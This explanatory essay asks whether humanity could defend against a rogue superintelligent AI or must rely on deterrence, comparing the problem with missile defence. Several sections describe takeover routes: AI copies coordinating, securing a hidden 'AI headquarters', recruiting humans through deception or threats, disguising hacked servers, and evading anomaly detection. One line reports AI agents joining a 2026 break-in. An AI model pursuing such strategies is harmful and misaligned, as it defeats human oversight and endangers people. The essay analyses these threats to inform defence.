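# Can humanity defend itself against a rogue superintelligent AI, or is deterrence the only option?

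## What the question asks and what it assumes about the attacker

A rogue superintelligent AI would be a computer system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task and acts outside human control. Nobody has built one, but the leading AI companies aim to build systems that can do anything a person can do, and many researchers expect much stronger systems to follow soon after. People who study the risk disagree about what humanity could do if such a system attacked. Some would rely on defences such as secure computers, vaccines, emergency shutdown and other AIs on the human side. Others think a much smarter opponent would get around all of these, so humanity would have to prevent the attack, either by deterring it with threats or by never building the system.

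Writers define superintelligence differently. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the technology, uses the word for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, go further and use it for a mind whose ability is limited only by the laws of physics. For most purposes, the word can simply mean an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

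A misaligned AI has goals that differ from what its developers and users intend. These goals need not involve feelings. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares them in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* to the way a chess program aims for checkmate. A rogue AI acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned AI is not necessarily rogue, since it might behave well for years because it has no opportunity to do otherwise. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses "potentially rogue" more broadly, for any autonomous AI that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, including one that somebody builds to kill people.

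### Defence, deterrence and prevention

A dangerous dog on a residential street illustrates the remaining terms. Defence means making an attack fail or do little harm, whatever the attacker wants; a closed gate stops the dog however angry it is. Reactive defence starts only after somebody has noticed the attack or the weakness, as when a passer-by sees the dog run at a child and grabs its collar. Hardening removes weaknesses in advance, as when somebody builds a high fence, which works even when nobody is watching. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making it expect a worse result from acting than from holding back. The dog could bite the postman, but it has learned that postmen carry a spray. Prevention means making sure nobody on the street gets such a dog.

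Deterrence can target the AI itself or the companies and governments that would build it. Deterring the AI requires that it has something to lose and that it believes the threat. MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) is a proposal to deter the builders, under which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. Such a threat can prevent the system from being built, but if it fails and the system gets loose, punishing the builders does nothing to stop it.

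"Deterrence is the only option" can mean two different things, and neither covers every proposal. MIRI wants an international ban, with tight control over hardware and advanced AI work allowed only at a limited number of monitored sites. States could agree to that because they fear the technology, without anyone threatening them, though enforcing the ban would probably involve threats.

"Defence" is also ambiguous, because people judge its success by different standards. The strictest is that no serious harm occurs. A weaker one, which is the one that matters for RAND's study of extinction, is that humanity survives. A third is that humans stay in control of their future. If an attack kills a million people before operators shut the AI down, defence has failed by the first standard but succeeded by the other two. If the AI wins and keeps some people alive in a reserve, humanity has survived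 but lost control of its future. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on MIRI's companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats such outcomes as mostly still catastrophic.

### Three attackers

How well any of these measures works depends on the opponent, and people who disagree about defence are often picturing different ones. Three are worth keeping apart:

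- Attacker (a) is one escaped system of roughly human ability. It has the skills of a competent professional and runs on a machine its owners do not control. It starts with no money, no allies and no hardware beyond what it can steal.
- Attacker (b) is a very large number of coordinated copies, each of human-level ability. No single copy can do anything a skilled person could not.
- Attacker (c) can invent weapons and science unknown to its opponents. Only this one is a superintelligence in the full sense.

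They could also be stages of one process. An escaped system that finds enough computing power can copy itself and become (b), and a large population of digital researchers could work on building (c).

### Why numbers alone might be enough

The best-known argument that (b) could be enough to defeat humanity is in Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. By defeat he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets motive aside and supposes that AIs with human-like research and planning skills coordinate to overthrow us.

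Karnofsky begins with a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do. Such a system takes far more computing power to train than to run. He takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumes 10^30 arithmetic operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for running one copy. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run some 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky puts this at over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

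The number of copies depends only on the ratio of training cost to running cost. If each copy cost ten times as much to run and nothing else changed, the count would fall to about 30 million. Cotra's central estimate for running costs is about ten times Karnofsky's figure, but her central estimate for training is also higher, and Karnofsky notes that using her central figures throughout would give more copies.

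The copies then earn money, rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the same chips, which could bring their number into the billions.

Karnofsky accepts that rogue AIs would have a harder time if people could switch off their servers, but argues that they need only some property that is safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later, and have those allies rent servers in their own names. They might exploit security holes to use a company's machines while making them appear to be doing the company's work. If AIs already operate many military drones, they might hold some territory, or strike a deal with a government. They could use a headquarters to make money, develop weapons, infiltrate other computers and help to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. It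 could also become dangerous enough that deterrence would protect the AIs from humans, who would hesitate to attack it as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

He also rejects the hope that AIs controlled by many different people would keep one another in check. If the AIs share goals that differ from ours and cooperate, the outcome depends on their total number and resources compared with those of humans. Warning signs might not help much either, because AIs could act like rebels in a civil war, who mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks but join the fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together.

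The head count can be checked against an October 2025 estimate from the research group Epoch AI. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The range is wide because it is hard to define one digital worker. Epoch put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Dividing that by the 240,000 tokens a person gets through in a working day of thought gives 80 million workers. Dividing it instead by the tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of human software tasks gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Comparing the company's computing power with that of a human brain gives only about 100,000.

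A year later, Li and Bye (2026) gave larger numbers in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They used memory-chip shipments to estimate how many agents the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. Running day and night on the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, the figure is 8 billion. Capacity is also growing faster than the chip count suggests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that raw computing power rose only 2.6 times over the same period.

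These figures cover the world's hardware, which many firms own and use to run competing models, and they count hours of work regardless of quality. Even so, they suggest that Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions of copies is no longer extravagant. It is less clear whether that many copies could do the work of hundreds of millions of people. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report that Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises, argues that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers may cap their progress. These limits probably matter more for a long research programme, where each step depends on the last, than for searching millions of programs for security holes.

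Karnofsky's argument that there could be many AI copies is stronger than his argument that they could establish a secure base. For the second, he lists plausible routes that he himself calls speculative. He also assumes, without trying to prove it, that the copies would coordinate. If half of them stayed loyal to humans, each side would have the same number of copies.

### What greater intelligence adds

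MIRI's case for attacker (c) starts with speed. Its researchers ask the reader to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week would bring about 192 years of scientific thought. They consider this a minimum because transistors switch millions to billions of times faster than synapses, and because digital minds may also think in better ways than ours. On this view, the AI would win because it would have technology its opponents had never seen, as a modern army would against an eleventh-century one.

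MIRI also expects a one-sided conflict. It thinks the AI would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively, and could prepare many attacks at once, only one of which would have to work.

The strongest objection is that thinking is only part of invention. Suppose a weapons project takes ten years, eight spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. An attacker that thinks ten thousand times faster than humans would finish the eight years of thinking in seven hours, but the experiments would still take two years, so the project would go only five times faster. In general, if a fraction *p* of the work is thinking and thinking speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), which can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*) however large *s* is. To finish the ten-year project in five weeks, the attacker would have to cut the experiments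 from two years to about five weeks.

MIRI concedes that tests are a bottleneck but argues that a fast thinker would find ways to need fewer of them. Designers of space probes already plan carefully and run cheap simulations, because every real test is slow and expensive. An AI could treat every project that way. It could also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, on which experiments run quickly. This argument is reasonable for some technologies but weaker where nobody yet has the data to build a trustworthy simulation. How many weapons fall into that class is an empirical question that neither side has settled.

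Physics also limits what an attacker can do. Heninger and Johnson object to the common assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded power. Chaotic systems such as the weather give reason to doubt it. In these systems a small measurement error grows exponentially, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds only the same fixed number of days to a useful forecast, however intelligent the forecaster is. An attacker that cannot foresee everything will sometimes be surprised, and its plans will sometimes fail.

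But MIRI's conclusion requires only a gap in intelligence wide enough for the AI to find one working attack the defenders have not thought of, not unlimited intelligence. The objections make the size of that gap uncertain and an AI victory within an afternoon less likely, though they don't show that the gap is small.

### One rogue copy or all of them

A single copy going rogue differs from every copy defecting at once in cause as well as scale, and the two cases leave the defenders in very different positions.

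Suppose 100 million copies of a model are running, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of going rogue in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 100 copies will go rogue that year. At least one almost certainly will, and the chance that all of them will is negligible. But copies of one model have the same parameters, so they share any flaw in them. If some event triggers that flaw in every copy, such as a signal that humans can no longer stop them, the chance that all defect is roughly the chance of that event. Making individual accidents rarer reduces the number of copies that go rogue independently, but may not make all of them defecting together any less likely.

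A lone rogue AI faces millions of loyal systems that could hunt for it, patch the holes it uses and compete with it for money and servers. In the comments on *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that a single AI would have to be better than the vast majority of agents, human and artificial, to take control, and called this extremely unlikely because specialists outperform generalists. Another replied that an unspecialised AI might in time surpass even the most specialised humans, but this doesn't address competition from other AIs. If all copies of an AI defect together, those other AIs join the attack, and the defenders lose their tools as it begins.

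Karnofsky thinks limiting the number of AIs could make a lone rogue more dangerous, even though it might seem to solve both problems. The world would be full of computing power with no AIs on it, which he describes, quoting Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system could break into a few servers, copy itself, recruit some people and rent more hardware, and from outside this might look like an ordinary trading firm. Bengio adds that digital copies can pool what each learns, so the group would improve faster than any human organisation of the same size.

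Some cases fall in between. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined the attack, while others that could have joined did not.

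## Missile defence: how a shield works and why some missiles get through

Governments have never fought a superintelligent AI, but they have spent decades trying to stop nuclear missiles. In both cases, the defender faces an intelligent opponent, and a few mistakes could be disastrous. The United States has spent about $400 billion (in 2020 prices) on missile defence since 1957, so there is a long record of how well interception works.

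An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket with a range above 5,500 kilometres that can carry one or more nuclear warheads. Its engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in about a minute. A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, 11,000 kilometres away.

### From launch to impact

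Only one deployed system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), protects the American mainland from such missiles. It tries to hit warheads while they coast through space, using 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a report by a panel of physicists for the American Physical Society, found weaknesses at every stage of an interception.

Heat-sensing satellites and forward radars detect the launch within about a minute. Working out what the rocket is and where it is heading takes longer, so commanders may want to wait until they can rule out a false alarm or a different type of missile. GMD leaves time for some delay because the warhead will coast for at least 20 minutes, but a system that attacks the missile while its engines are still burning does not.

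Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the objects the missile has released. An attacker could fire at these few radars or blind them. A one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the radars would have difficulty tracking any warhead behind it. Another radar, which is better at telling objects apart, floats on a platform based in Hawaii, but it helps only if its crew has moved it to the right place beforehand.

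The hardest step is telling the warhead from everything travelling with it. Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. The interceptor's heat sensor picks up these objects only about a minute before impact, as points of light, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. The atmosphere strips light decoys away only in the final ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes.

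Each interceptor releases a "kill vehicle" 1.4 metres long, which has to ram a target about a metre long. Any interceptor may miss, so the plan is to fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. At four per object, GMD's 44 interceptors can cover 11 objects, but ten missiles that each released one warhead and one convincing decoy would present 20.

After a collision, the defender has to find out whether the interceptor destroyed the warhead. GMD relies on a radar in Alaska and on 22 small sensors aboard commercial satellites to detect the flash. These sensors might be able to tell a heavy warhead from a balloon, but the panel doubted that they could tell it from a piece of the rocket.

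If the defenders could reliably check whether an interceptor had hit its target, they could save interceptors by firing again only at the warheads that survived. The United States has never tested GMD this way. A mistaken check would either let a warhead through by wrongly showing a hit or waste interceptors on debris by wrongly showing a miss.

### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose one interceptor destroys its target with probability *p*, and the defenders fire *k* interceptors at each warhead. If the shots are independent, meaning that one miss doesn't make another more likely, a warhead survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) uses this to calculate the chance that none of the *W* warheads in an attack gets through, which is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*W*.

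If *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 2, each warhead has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of surviving. Against 10 warheads, the chance that the defence stops them all is 0.96^10, or about 66%. Against 1,000 warheads, about 40 get through on average, and the chance that none does is roughly two in a billion billion. The table shows how the result changes with the number of shots, keeping *p* at 0.8.

| Shots per warhead | Chance that a given warhead survives | Chance of stopping all of 10 | Average arrivals out of 1,000 | Interceptors needed for 1,000 |
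|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 66% | 40 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 98% | 1.6 | 4,000 |

If shots fail independently, each extra one cuts the leakage to a fifth of what it was, and a rich defender could protect itself by buying more interceptors. In practice, many faults are shared between shots, so extra shots help less than these figures suggest.

Wilkening therefore separates faults that spoil one shot from faults that spoil every shot at a target. If the radar loses a warhead, or the software labels it a decoy, more interceptors don't help. If this happens to 5% of warheads and the defenders take two shots at each of the others, they stop 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2% of the attack. The chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of 10 falls from 66% to 40%, and in an attack of 1,000, about 88 get through. Even with unlimited interceptors, the chance of stopping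 all 10 would be only 60%, and 50 out of 1,000 would get through.

A single fault, such as a design flaw shared by all the kill vehicles, can also affect every interception. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that disables the whole system, an average of 88 out of 1,000 warheads again get through. But usually about 40 get through, and one time in twenty all 1,000 do. Copies of one AI model raise the same problem, because they can all share a flaw.

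Defenders can mistake fewer warheads for decoys by treating every doubtful object as a warhead, but then they have to shoot at more decoys. If 10 warheads arrive among 90 decoys and half of the decoys pass as warheads, the defenders need 110 interceptors to fire twice at each of the 55 apparent warheads.

Nobody knows *p* in advance either. Wilkening reported that designers in the 1990s seemed to expect 0.80 to 0.85. His figure for the American Patriot interceptors in the 1991 Gulf War was between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly lower. The Iraqis had not tried to fool the interceptors, but their missiles were so badly designed that they broke up and swerved by accident. If *p* is 0.25 and the defender fires two interceptors at each warhead, the chance of stopping all 10 warheads is about 1 in 4,000.

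### Nitze's test

A defence that works today may fail once the opponent responds to it. In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*), Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, proposed two tests for any missile shield. Time reported that he wanted it to be able to survive an attack on itself and to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defences would be cheaper than adding offensive weapons. If defences cost more, the opponent would build more missiles, the defender would build more interceptors, and the defender would run out of money first.

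"At the margin" means comparing the cost of one more missile with the cost of countering it, not the total costs of the two arsenals. The American Physical Society's panel put the price of one more ICBM at about $20 million, based on an American model, and the price of a current GMD interceptor at about $70 million. Using two interceptors against the extra missile would cost seven times as much as the missile. If it also carried nine decoys that the defenders couldn't identify, they would need 20 interceptors, which would cost $1.4 billion, or 70 times as much as the missile.

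Supporters of missile defence have disputed both the cost figures and the reliance on Nitze's criteria. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that most Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics alleged. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, questions why those criteria have dominated the American debate since 1985, given that cost is only one of many standards that planners, engineers and presidents might use to judge a defence.

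This second complaint has some merit. A city is worth far more than $1.4 billion, so a defender might sensibly spend much more to stop each missile than the attacker spends to add it, if the attacker were too poor to exploit the difference. The United States can far outspend North Korea. Nitze's test is most useful against an opponent that can keep adding weapons, as the Soviet Union could and as a rogue AI might if it could copy itself cheaply.

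### From Star Wars to a limited shield

Nitze was setting conditions for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In March 1983 Reagan asked whether people could live free of the threat of nuclear retaliation if the United States could destroy Soviet missiles before they landed. He hoped to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The government described SDI as a research programme and only a first step towards that goal (Reagan Library, 2025).

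The Soviet government responded to SDI much as Nitze's test would predict. In February 1985 a senior American diplomat noted privately that the Soviets were arguing SDI would force them to build up their missiles instead of reducing them. During the Cold War each superpower deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads, partly because planners feared the other side's defences might stop some of them. If a defence let through 4% of 10,000 warheads, 400 would arrive.

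SDI had cost about $30 billion by 1993 but never produced the shield that Reagan had described. Two of its former directors, Henry Cooper and James Abrahamson, argued that year that the money had brought real benefits (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, *From the Archive*, 2023). That may be true of the technology, but the United States lowered its ambitions. In 1999 Congress called for a defence against limited attacks, such as a few missiles from North Korea or an accidental launch by Russia or China. President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted both superpowers' defences, so that the country could build such a defence. According to *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025), policy stayed fairly consistent under later presidents. The United States continued to rely on the threat of retaliation to deter Russian and Chinese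 missile attacks.

GMD, which came out of that decision, hit its target in 11 of 20 tests (55%) between 1999 and early 2025. If misses were independent, firing four interceptors at each warhead would let about 4% of warheads through, the same as firing two with an 80% hit rate. But the tests were easier than a real attack would be. Only two used targets with the range of an ICBM, and none involved several missiles at once. In every successful test, the organisers had chosen a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they used decoys, they chose ones much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and gave the interceptor data on the difference in advance.

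The American Physical Society's panel asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched in quick succession. It left out Russia and China, whose forces are larger and more advanced. The panel concluded that even against this smaller threat, American capabilities were low and would probably stay low for 15 years. The Pentagon's testing office was more positive, finding that GMD, with its full set of sensors, had shown that it could defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The two judgements are compatible, since the panel also thought that the system might cope with the simplest attacks. The panel and the office disagree mainly about how long North Korea's attacks will stay simple, and the panel pointed out that North Korea is already working on decoys and multiple warheads.

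### Golden Dome and the problem of orbits

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious shield, now called Golden Dome. According to Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle*, he announced in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion and be working before his term ended. The plan revives the idea of putting interceptors in space, where they could hit missiles while the engines were still burning. That would avoid most of the trouble with decoy balloons, because the missile would not yet have released them.

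An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth while the Earth turns beneath it, so it spends most of its time over oceans and countries that aren't firing missiles. The American Physical Society's panel assumed an interceptor that could travel about 1,000 kilometres before a slow-burning missile shut down its engines. A circle of that radius covers less than 1% of the Earth's surface, so nearly all the interceptors are out of reach at any moment, and the defender has to keep hundreds in orbit to be sure that one is close enough.

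Launching several missiles together multiplies the problem. The satellites take about 200 seconds to move round and fill the gap left by those that have fired, so ten missiles launched within that time need about ten times as many interceptors as one. The panel made these estimates for two North Korean missiles, the slow-burning Hwasong-15 and the fast-burning Hwasong-18:

| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | If commanders have 30 seconds to decide |
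|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The fast-burning missile is harder to stop because an interceptor has about 120 seconds to reach it instead of 220. With roughly half the time, the interceptor can cover about half the distance and protect about a quarter of the area, so the defender needs about four times as many interceptors. These figures favour the defence because they assume perfectly reliable interceptors and leave Alaska and the northern parts of the mainland undefended.

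*Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (Congressional Budget Office, May 2026), the newest official estimate, puts the cost of a shield with one layer of interceptors in space and three on the surface at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The government had not published a full design, so the office's analysts based the estimate on one they devised. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, the Pentagon's figure is about $185 billion, but that covers only ten years.

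Space interceptors account for about 60% of the larger sum. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* describes a layer of 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, enough to engage ten ICBMs at once. The satellites have to fly so low that air drag brings them down after about five years. The first set would cost about $170 billion, and replacements about $34 billion a year. Over 20 years, the space layer would cost about $72 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

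The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* notes that even the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large attack. Stein, Lewis and Lair reached a similar view of the space layer in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (September 2026). They estimated that it would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, and judged that Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures.

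The space layer may never be built. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, has told Congress that the Pentagon will not produce the space interceptors unless it can do so affordably. Without the space layer, the budget office's total falls to $448 billion, according to Defense One (2026). The American Physical Society's panel thought that lower launch prices might cut the layer's cost by a factor of ten or more. But it had also estimated that the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times as much as the attacker for each extra missile, so a tenfold saving would still leave a ratio of about 100 to 1.

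### What a leaky shield is good for

Many supporters of missile defence don't claim it will stop everything. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defence can protect an entire country all the time. He also pointed out that the budget office had to assume the number and type of space interceptors Golden Dome would use.

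Supporters of missile defence mainly argue that a partial defence can discourage an attack. Suppose a government with one missile faces a shield that stops 96% of warheads. If the government fires, it will probably achieve nothing and still suffer retaliation. It could improve its odds by firing more missiles, but then it could no longer pass the attack off as a limited warning. The US government's 2022 review of missile defence listed similar aims: making small coercive attacks harder, creating doubt about whether an attack would succeed, reassuring allies, and limiting the damage if deterrence failed. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* adds that a shield gives leaders more time and more options in a crisis.

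Supporters can also point to successes in war. In April 2024 Iran fired about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. The drones and cruise missiles all failed or were shot down. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own, and Israel and the United States intercepted perhaps 60 to 80% of the rest. About ten hit their targets, including two air bases, and did little damage.

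This was a success, but Iran had given advance warning, and its missiles were slower than ICBMs and carried conventional explosives. Defence against a nuclear attack has to meet a higher standard, because ten nuclear warheads on cities would be among the worst disasters in history. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that the record of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, is no evidence that an American shield would work. The rockets Iron Dome faces are small, slow and unaccompanied by decoys.

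The case for a limited shield against a small, poor opponent is therefore reasonable, provided that nobody takes greater risks because of it. The case is much weaker against a large opponent that can respond by building more missiles. China may be building several hundred new missile silos, and Russia has announced weapons designed to get round American defences, including an underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

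### Star Wars as an argument about AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known proposal for deterring states from a race to superintelligence, also cites SDI as a case in which a great deal of money failed to buy an impermeable defence. The paper argues that AI will often favour attackers, at least when terrorists use it to design pathogens or to hack power grids and water systems. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a new disease. Operators of old infrastructure may leave known software holes open for years, and an attacker needs only one hole that the defenders have overlooked.

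They make this argument about people who misuse AI and don't extend it to a rogue AI, but it would be odd if an AI acting for itself had a harder time than a terrorist using it.

The failure of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is weaker evidence against defending ourselves from AI than it may seem. SDI was judged by whether it could stop every one of thousands of nuclear warheads, and its method needed a new interceptor for each new missile. Some defences against AI don't need a new countermeasure for each attack. When engineers fix a hole in a program, every computer that installs the fix is protected against all attacks through that hole. There is no comparable way to harden a city against a nuclear explosion. SDI's failure is therefore evidence mainly against plans to stop a superintelligence's attacks one by one after it has launched them.

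Hendrycks and colleagues also allow that missile defence could one day work, and they list a working missile shield among the "superweapons" that advanced AI might give a state. They even worry about defences succeeding, because their scheme, MAIM, needs data centres to remain open to sabotage. They cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent for agreeing to stay vulnerable.

### Missiles and rogue AI compared

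Missile defenders know roughly what kind of object to look for. Once a missile's engines stop, gravity determines its path, and analysts can use public information to estimate how long the engines burn. Defenders still get surprises, as the Patriot crews did in 1991. A rogue AI, by contrast, might attack through software, a pathogen, hired helpers or several of these together. Defenders could prepare for the methods that people already know, but not for those that only a superintelligence would invent.

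The *origin* of a missile matters almost as much. GMD's radars and interceptors are positioned for missiles from North Korea, which would fly over the north, so a missile from an unexpected direction would meet a much thinner defence. Knowing where a missile came from also tells the victim whom to punish. A rogue AI, by contrast, could run on machines in many countries at once. It would still need chips and electricity, which limits where large numbers of copies can hide, but searching the world's data centres is a very different task from watching a few launch areas.

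*Warning time* partly favours defenders against a rogue AI. An ICBM gives missile defenders at most 40 minutes, and a system that must strike while the engines burn gives commanders almost no time to think. A rogue AI that had to earn money, copy itself and build weapons might need months or years, during which an auditor or a suspicious engineer could discover it. But nothing would mark the start of its attack as plainly as a rocket's exhaust marks a launch. If the AI stayed hidden until it was ready, the defenders could not use that time, and the final strike might come faster than a missile.

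Hostile states and rogue AIs can both adapt to a defence, but at very different speeds. States take a decade or more to develop major weapons, and a warhead already in flight can do little beyond a few planned manoeuvres. States can also avoid a shield altogether. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how a weaker state facing an AI-assisted missile defence could threaten to set off a hidden stockpile at home, leaving nothing to intercept. A rogue AI could change its methods during the attack, perhaps within minutes of a failure. Software defenders can write and distribute a fix in hours, whereas the United States needs years to field a new interceptor. Whether they could keep up with a rogue AI would depend largely on whether they had AIs of similar ability.

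The last difference is how many *failures* the defenders can tolerate. One warhead over a large city could kill a million people, so a missile shield gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect. Most failures against an AI would be much less serious, since a stolen password or a hacked server kills nobody, and defenders can often repair the damage before the attacker exploits it further. But an escaped AI can copy itself and a pathogen can spread, so some failures can keep growing in a way that a warhead's explosion does not. Hendrycks and colleagues think that one powerful system on the loose might permanently end human control. If they are right, defenders can survive many small failures only if they catch each one before it grows.

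## Why coverage gets harder: perimeters and numbers of weak points

Missile defenders know roughly where an attack will come from, but defenders against a rogue AI may have to watch every place where it could act. The work this takes depends on the shape of what they guard and the number of weak points in it.

### Lines, domes and volumes

Imagine a flat, round country with a radius of 1,000 kilometres, where each guard post can watch everything within 10 kilometres. If attackers can only walk in, the posts have to cover the border, which is about 6,283 kilometres long. Each post covers 20 kilometres of it, so the country needs about 314 posts.

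If attackers can also arrive from above, the posts have to cover a dome over the country. The dome has an area of about 6.3 million square kilometres and each post covers a circle of 314 square kilometres, so the number of posts rises to 20,000. If attackers could be anywhere under the dome, the posts have to fill it. The dome encloses 2.1 billion cubic kilometres and each post watches a ball of about 4,200 cubic kilometres, so filling it takes about 500,000 posts.

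| What the posts cover | Formula (*R* = radius, *r* = range of a post) | Posts needed | Posts needed if the radius doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | π*R*/*r* | 314 | 628 |
| Dome | 2*R*²/*r*² | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Whole volume | *R*³/2*r*³ | 500,000 | 4,000,000 |

These figures ignore the overlap needed to close gaps between circles or balls, so a real system would need more posts. But longer-range sensors help most where the most posts are needed. Doubling each post's range halves the number needed for the border and cuts the number for the whole volume to an eighth.

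Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Shadow*, which Gwern quotes at length in the essay *Colder Wars*, contains a version of this argument. A character planning Earth's defence against an alien fleet points out that the enemy could come from any direction, and that moving the defences further out means building more of them. He calls this "the classic problem of defense, cubed". The number of posts needed to cover a closed shell actually grows with the square of its radius, and with the cube only if the defender must also watch everything inside.

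The character concludes that Earth should give up on defence and attack the aliens' home world first. People who think humanity can only prevent or deter an attack by a superintelligence sometimes reason similarly, but geometry alone doesn't justify the conclusion. A single post at the centre of the country could cover the whole volume if it had a detection range of 1,000 kilometres.

### Attackers who start inside

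A closed border or dome protects only against attackers who start outside it, and a rogue AI might start inside. A company that trains an AI runs it on machines behind the company's own security, and may give it passwords, money and permission to change software.

Defenders can instead draw smaller perimeters around the most important sites, such as power stations, laboratories that make DNA, and data centres. In the example, guarding 1,000 such sites with one post each would take 1,000 posts instead of 500,000. But nobody would be watching the land in between, and the defenders would have to know in advance which sites mattered.

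Defenders can also look for unusual behaviour inside the perimeter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes defensive AI that learns what normal activity looks like, flags anything different and contains the threat, much as an immune system does. But false alarms increase with the amount of activity. If such a system checks 10 million harmless actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, people or other programs have 10,000 false alarms a day to investigate. A capable AI could also learn to make its actions look normal.

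In a computer network, the number of connections to watch can grow faster than the number of machines. If every machine can contact every other, 1,000 machines have 499,500 possible connections, and 2,000 machines have almost 2 million. Network defenders have an advantage over the guards of a physical space because they can remove connections nobody needs.

### Attacks from space

Space has no borders or mountain passes to channel an attacker, so an enemy with weapons there could approach Earth from several directions at once. *Colder Wars* considers an enemy that pushes asteroids or comets towards a planet. The attacker could prepare out of sight in the Kuiper Belt, a region of icy objects beyond Neptune where an estimated 70,000 bodies are more than 100 kilometres across, and could blacken its chosen object with soot to make it harder to see. The victims might learn only that the object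 came from their own solar system, so they wouldn't know whom to punish.

A rogue AI that wanted to build up its strength in space would first need rockets, which leave from a small number of known sites and are hard to launch unnoticed. It would also need mines and factories that could run and repair themselves far from Earth, which nobody has built. But if it built them, it could expand where people would struggle to interfere.

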